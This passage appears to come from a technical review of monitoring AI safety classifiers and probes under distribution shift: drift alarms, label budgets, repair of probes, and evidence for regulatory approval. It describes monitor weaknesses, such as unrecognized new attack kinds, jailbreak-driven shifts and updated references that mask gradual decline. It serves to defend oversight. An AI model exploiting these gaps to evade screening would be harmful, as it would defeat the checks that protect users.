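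The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, is misleading here. It is calculated as (Σw)² / Σw² and gives the number of equally weighted cases that would provide the same precision. After the collapse it was 300, the highest possible value, which normally means the weights are fine. Testing the regression on inputs it has not seen is more informative. In a check without any shift, the regression for one of the small classifiers was 94% accurate on its training inputs but had an AUC of 0.53 on others, so it had memorized the training inputs.

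Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they vary most prevented the collapse for both large classifiers:

| Share of sets with the correct label, after a shift to jailbreak prompts | All coordinates | 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.5% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 89.5% |

With 64 directions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128 both did. Leong measured the recovery for this one shift only.

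The recovery may also be less useful than it looks. A set that contains both labels always includes the correct one, so a system can include the correct label 100% of the time by sending everything to reviewers. Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both. The labelled cases were also all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so the change went beyond the covariate shift that the theory covers.

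### Estimating whether each verdict is right

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) presents a monitor that directly estimates whether a safety classifier's verdicts are correct. The monitor uses two probes trained on the classifier's internal activations, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. Each probe estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the deploying company's written policy.

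The method uses two probes, one for each verdict, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Suppose a single probe gives the same value to a set of inputs, of which 80% have "safe" verdicts that are right 95% of the time and 20% have "unsafe" verdicts that are right 75% of the time. The best single estimate of accuracy for these inputs is 91%, which is 4 points too low for the "safe" verdicts and 16 points too high for the "unsafe" ones.

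Two probes agreed with the policy more often than one did in all 60 comparisons. The benefit came from letting each probe use different features. Once there were two probes, calibrating the two verdicts separately changed average agreement by less than 0.03 percentage points.

If the probes are well calibrated, the average of their correctness estimates equals the classifier's accuracy. But a shift can ruin that calibration, making the average unreliable just when it is most needed. The monitor therefore tracks how often the estimated correctness falls below each of two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.95, and raises an alarm if these rates stay above normal.

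To test the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training data and added them, one at a time, to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. The new category's share of traffic rose steadily from 0 to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected every category in all ten runs, when the new category's share had reached a median of 11.5%. By that point about 7,300 items had arrived, including about 420 from the new category.

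A KS test on the classifier's ordinary scores also detected all ten categories in every run. It detected them slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms in 90 streams without a shift, while the new monitor raised 14. The correctness estimate is therefore not clearly better as an alarm than the much simpler KS test.

Its main advantage is repair, because the probes can also correct verdicts. After an alarm, the system collects 300 labels, retrains the probes and checks them on another 300. It accepts the new probes if the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items wrongly blocked are each at most five percentage points worse than before the shift. If the probes fail, it collects more labels, up to four rounds in total. Of 100 episodes, 79 ended in an accepted repair, 64 of them in the first round. The median number of labels used was 600 and the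 maximum was 1,500. The other 21 episodes would have required fine-tuning the classifier.

"Repaired" means only that the new probes passed the check. In 35 of the 79 cases, they did not catch a larger share of harmful items than the old probes did. The check is also imprecise because its estimate of that share has a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points, about as large as the tolerance.

The method requires access to the classifier's internal activations, so it does not work for a classifier available only through another company's API. All the labels came from GPT-5-Nano, a language model acting as judge, which agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items. Any bias in its labels passes into the probes. The experiments also used artificial drift, introducing one new category at a time, and tested only one classifier.

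### What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, engineers can start with the easiest checks, looking for missing scores, a new prompt format or an update to the language model. An update means the classifier should be tested again, but it doesn't always need retraining. If none of these explains the alarm, the evaluator needs labeled examples.

#### How many labels

To find out whether the true positive rate has fallen from p₀ to p₁, the evaluator needs about

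n = (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

dangerous inputs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% risk of reporting one that has not happened.

| Fall in the true positive rate | Dangerous inputs needed | Random inputs to label if 20% are dangerous | If 0.1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 70 | 350 | 70,000 |
| 90% to 85% | 250 | 1,250 | 250,000 |
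| 90% to 88% | 1,470 | 7,350 | 1.5 million |

These numbers assume that the old rate is known exactly. If it is estimated from a sample the same size as the new one, detecting the fall from 90% to 80% takes about 160 dangerous inputs from each period. One of Sandoval and Topcu's 300-label checks contained 47 unsafe items. The rate before that shift was 81%, so the check could reliably detect only falls of about 15 points or more, three times the tolerance.

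Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the inputs into groups, sampling more heavily where errors are likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The groups can be bands of scores, but these need to be used with care. Suppose the alerts from a million messages include 850 harmful ones. Reviewers label 1,000 of the 20,000 messages that scored just below the threshold and find six harmful ones, which suggests about 120 misses in that band. They label another 1,000 of the 970,000 messages with low scores and find none.

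That would put the true positive rate at 88%. But finding none in 1,000 is also compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or about 2,900 harmful messages with low scores, which would put the true positive rate at only 22%. To narrow the range, the evaluator can use a different guard model to pick out suspicious messages with low scores, or send the classifier known harmful messages rewritten to resemble the new traffic.

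#### Which kind of shift

Labels also help identify the kind of shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests comparing the features within the dangerous and harmless groups separately, since a label shift leaves the distribution of features within each group unchanged. To check for a concept shift, reviewers can relabel a few hundred stored messages under the current rules and compare the results with the old labels.

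| Finding | Kind of shift | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups look as before, but their shares differ | Label shift | Correct the scores for the new share |
| New kinds of input, and stored messages keep their labels | Covariate shift | Measure the AUC on the new inputs |
| Stored messages get different labels | Concept shift | Relabel the data, then retrain |

Alarms can be sorted by cause automatically, but this is still experimental. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) correctly classified 93% of alarms caused by a changed share of cases and 86% of those caused by a concept shift. The test used a simulated stream in which every case had a label.

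#### Re-tune, retrain or withdraw

If the AUC on the new labels is about the same as before, a new threshold is usually enough, and where to set it depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are. If the AUC has fallen, the classifier needs new training examples. Xin and colleagues mainly chose training comments that the classifier got wrong or was likely to get wrong, including harmless comments it tended to flag. Training a small part of the model's weights on this selection raised the share of toxic comments caught from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different dataset.

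The company should withdraw the classifier if its true positive rate may be below an acceptable minimum and no repair can pass a check soon. Before deployment, the company should set that minimum and decide what to do if it withdraws the classifier, such as using human review, switching to another guard model or closing the feature.

After a repair, the monitor needs reference scores from the new traffic, but replacing the old scores each time can hide a gradual decline. Sandoval and Topcu ran several attack campaigns in a row and added each one to the reference after repairing the probes. In two of the five series, a later campaign caused no alarm because the reference contained so much similar material. Keeping the original reference scores and comparing new traffic with both sets would make a gradual decline easier to notice.

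## Presenting the evidence for approval in safety-critical use

Before a hospital or a chatbot company relies on a safety classifier, a regulator, an outside assessor or the company's own safety board has to approve it. The approver usually has to decide from documents alone, and several official texts now describe what those documents should contain.

### What the official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in the provisions. The checklist *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS,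 turns the requirement into practical items such as documented error rates and recorded tests under difficult conditions.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety rules have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues' summary, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. A sepsis alarm sold in Europe would probably be in the second group. The Act does not list screening chatbot messages as a high-risk use, so Article 15 would usually not bind a classifier that does only that.

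The details should come from European standards. The European Commission has requested standards on robustness, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. DIN, the German standards body, still lists the standard on accuracy and robustness as a draft on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications that respond to the AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice will apply them to each branch of aviation. In June 2026, the agency published a concept paper that extends earlier guidance to systems that operate without a person present, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

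In a summary for other regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works within its declared operational domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. The evidence should include robustness tests in normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and a way to detect data drift after deployment. The summary does not mention formal proofs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) presents a method for defining the domain of an AI component in line with EASA's guidelines. For a collision-avoidance system, the method produced a more detailed definition than others for the same use.

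EASA's guidance suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. With ten intervals per feature, the five inputs of the collision-avoidance networks described earlier would give 100,000 boxes. The 66 features of the sepsis alarm would give 10⁶⁶, so its evaluator would have to define the domain by a few named conditions instead, such as age group and type of ward.

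US guidance on medical devices covers changes to a model. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then authorizes the listed changes in advance. The current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), is final but not legally binding. The December 2024 version (FDA, 2024) describes three parts of a plan: a list of specific changes, a protocol for testing each one against preset limits, and an assessment of benefits and risks. Test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application.

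Such a plan may cover changes such as new makes of imaging equipment. The maker of a mammography system could therefore state in advance how it will reset the threshold for a new X-ray machine, which data it will use, and what limit it will set on missed cancers. The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is a set of voluntary international documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys the available methods (ISO, 2021). Part 2 is a full standard on formal proofs (ISO, 2023). Part 3 is a draft on statistical tests (ISO, 2025), which BSI, the British standards body, released in February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (BSI, 2026).

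The draft of Part 3 gives the most detailed instructions for testing. Evaluators must describe the domain and the changes the system is likely to encounter, and justify a pass mark before they start. They test each change separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, they repeat the tests on newly collected data with the same pass marks, more often if the risk is high. In one example, they add a random web address to the end of a text and check that the output stays the same, which would be a hard test for a probe that reads only the last token.

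| Text | Status | Stated domain | Tests | Formal proof | Monitoring | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, duties postponed | Intended purpose and known limits | Yes | Not required | Yes, under other articles | None |
| EASA guidance | Proposals | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned in EASA's summary | Yes | None in EASA's summary |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, not binding | Intended patients and settings | Yes | Not required | Yes, where applicable | Manufacturer sets it in advance |
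| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard since 2023 | Yes, with bounds | Complement to proof | Yes | Yes | User sets it |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | User sets it in advance |

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, explains why general limits are so rare. Critical Systems Labs quote it as saying that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to make its own argument.

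### Certifying a product and proving a property

In earlier sections, a certificate was a proof about a classifier, but regulators use the word for a judgement about acceptable risk. When an aviation authority certifies a product, it decides that people may use a particular version of it for a stated purpose. The authority draws on tests, design documents and the maker's procedures, and it can withdraw the certificate. A proof does not depend on that evidence, and it stays true as long as the network and the stated region stay the same, even if the product turns out to be dangerous.

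An aircraft using one of the collision-avoidance networks verified with Reluplex could still crash if a sensor gave the wrong distance, if the software on board differed from the verified network, or if the proved rules did not cover a dangerous situation.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) shows how a fact about a neural network can be used in a safety argument for the product that contains it. The report, which the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored but has not adopted as policy, considers a hypothetical system that uses cameras and a neural network to steer an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. It places the system in the strictest safety category, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

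The argument for approval has to establish three properties. Intent means that the written requirements match what the aircraft needs. Correctness means that the system meets those requirements in all foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm. A robustness proof mainly supports correctness. A message classifier could follow its company's content rules perfectly and still fail on intent if the rules left out a kind of attack.

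### Assembling the case

A robustness case starts with a claim specific enough that a test could refute it. The claim should name the classifier's version and threshold, and give a limit for each kind of error. It should also state the conditions in which it holds and what happens to inputs outside them. The evaluator then attaches evidence to each part of the claim, lists what the evidence does not establish, and names the events that would end the approval. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a similar claims-based approach for US military AI.

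The following page is an invented example for a linear probe that screens messages to a chatbot. The figures after "at least" and "at most" are 95% confidence limits.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3 of the probe, with a threshold of 0.9, catches at least 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks of the kinds in its training data, and flags at most 1.5% of harmless messages. This includes messages with typing errors, rewording or both. |
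| Conditions | English messages of up to 4,000 tokens, sent to version 2.1 of the language model, under the content rules of October 2026. A guard model screens all other messages. |
| Attacks caught, of 2,000 | Unaltered: 1,880 (at least 93.1%). Typing errors: 1,840 (at least 91.0%). Rewording: 1,830 (at least 90.5%). Both: 1,806 (at least 89.2%, **fail**). |
| Harmless messages flagged, of 20,000 | From 240 (unaltered) to 270 (both changes), so at most 1.5%. |
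| Proof | For 1,700 of the 1,880 unaltered attacks caught, no change of up to 1% of the embedding's length can flip the verdict. |
| Known gaps | The probe catches only 900 of 2,000 attacks from a source that supplied no training data. Nobody has tested attacks that unfold over several turns. |
| Monitoring | Staff send 500 known attacks a week and investigate if the probe catches fewer than 455. |
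| Planned change | After an update to the language model, engineers may reset the threshold. The approval continues if the probe then passes every test above on fresh messages. |
| Approval ends if | The language model, probe or threshold changes outside the plan, the content rules change, the service opens to a new group of users, or an alarm stays unexplained for two weeks. |

The probe caught 90.3% of the attacks that had both kinds of change, which is above the required minimum of 90%. It still fails the requirement because, with a sample of 2,000, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89.2%. The company should not lower the minimum to 89% after seeing the result. It can test more messages if its plan allowed for that, improve the probe and test it on new messages, or ask the approver to accept the shortfall openly.

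The first gap is more serious. Software can check a message's length or language and send the message elsewhere if it falls outside the claim's conditions, but it cannot reliably recognize a new kind of attack. The words "of the kinds in its training data" therefore limit the claim without protecting anyone from new attacks. An approver who needs that protection would have to require a second safeguard.

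The proof has a small but useful role. Khatri found a change of about 1% when the batch size changed, and the proof shows that a rounding shift of that size, in any direction, cannot flip the result for those 1,700 messages. For the other 180 attacks, a flip is possible but unlikely.

A new version of the language model ends the approval by default because Shire and Kim found that an update can halve the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches. Without the planned-change entry, the company would need a new approval for every update, which would give it a reason to delay updates or not report them.

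### Proof or testing as grounds for approval

Kezins and colleagues concluded from their work on harmful prompts that good test results cannot replace formal verification. ISO says more generally in Part 2 of its series that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, "but proving it requires some form of formal analysis".

This argument is most convincing for rare, catastrophic failures. Regulators expect such failures to occur on large airliners less than about once in a billion flight hours. When a test finds no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Demonstrating the required rate by testing alone would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The collision-avoidance system's earlier certification used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, they could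 only have shown a failure rate below two per million encounters. Reluplex's proofs, by contrast, cover every input in the stated conditions.

Those proofs were meaningful because the networks' inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could describe a dangerous situation as a range for each input. ISO also uses collision avoidance as its example of a domain where a rule can cover all valid inputs. It notes that this is harder when individual features have no meaning of their own, which is true of an embedding's coordinates.

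When nobody can describe the dangerous inputs, a verifier has to draw regions around known examples, and ISO concedes that the resulting guarantees do not extend to other examples. Those who favour realistic tests and monitoring can start from this concession, because almost every message or X-ray image that a classifier processes in use is new.

The British mammography trial supports this side. Even if the developers had correctly proved that no small change in the pixels could alter the system's results on the images from about 2016, the system would still have marked two and a half times as many women for recall as the first human reader did. The likely causes, such as newer machines and stricter readers, are not small pixel changes in the old images. Comparing the system with the human readers revealed the problem, which did no harm only because nobody acted on the system's results.

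Whether a proof is worth the effort depends on how rare failures must be and whether anyone can describe the dangerous inputs. In aircraft collision avoidance, failures must be extremely rare and engineers can describe the dangerous inputs, so proofs are worth the effort, together with tests of the sensors and the rest of the aircraft. For a message classifier that has to catch 90% of attacks, testing on a few thousand realistic messages can show whether it meets that target, and a proof about a region of embeddings adds little beyond narrow matters such as rounding.

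The hardest case is a classifier that is the only barrier to a catastrophe and whose inputs nobody can describe in advance, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Neither kind of evidence can support a claim of one failure in a billion for such a classifier. The approver can instead limit how much depends on it. EASA applies this principle to AI tools in aviation, which may not need their own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A two-stage screening system only partly meets that standard, because the second stage never checks the messages that the first stage passes.
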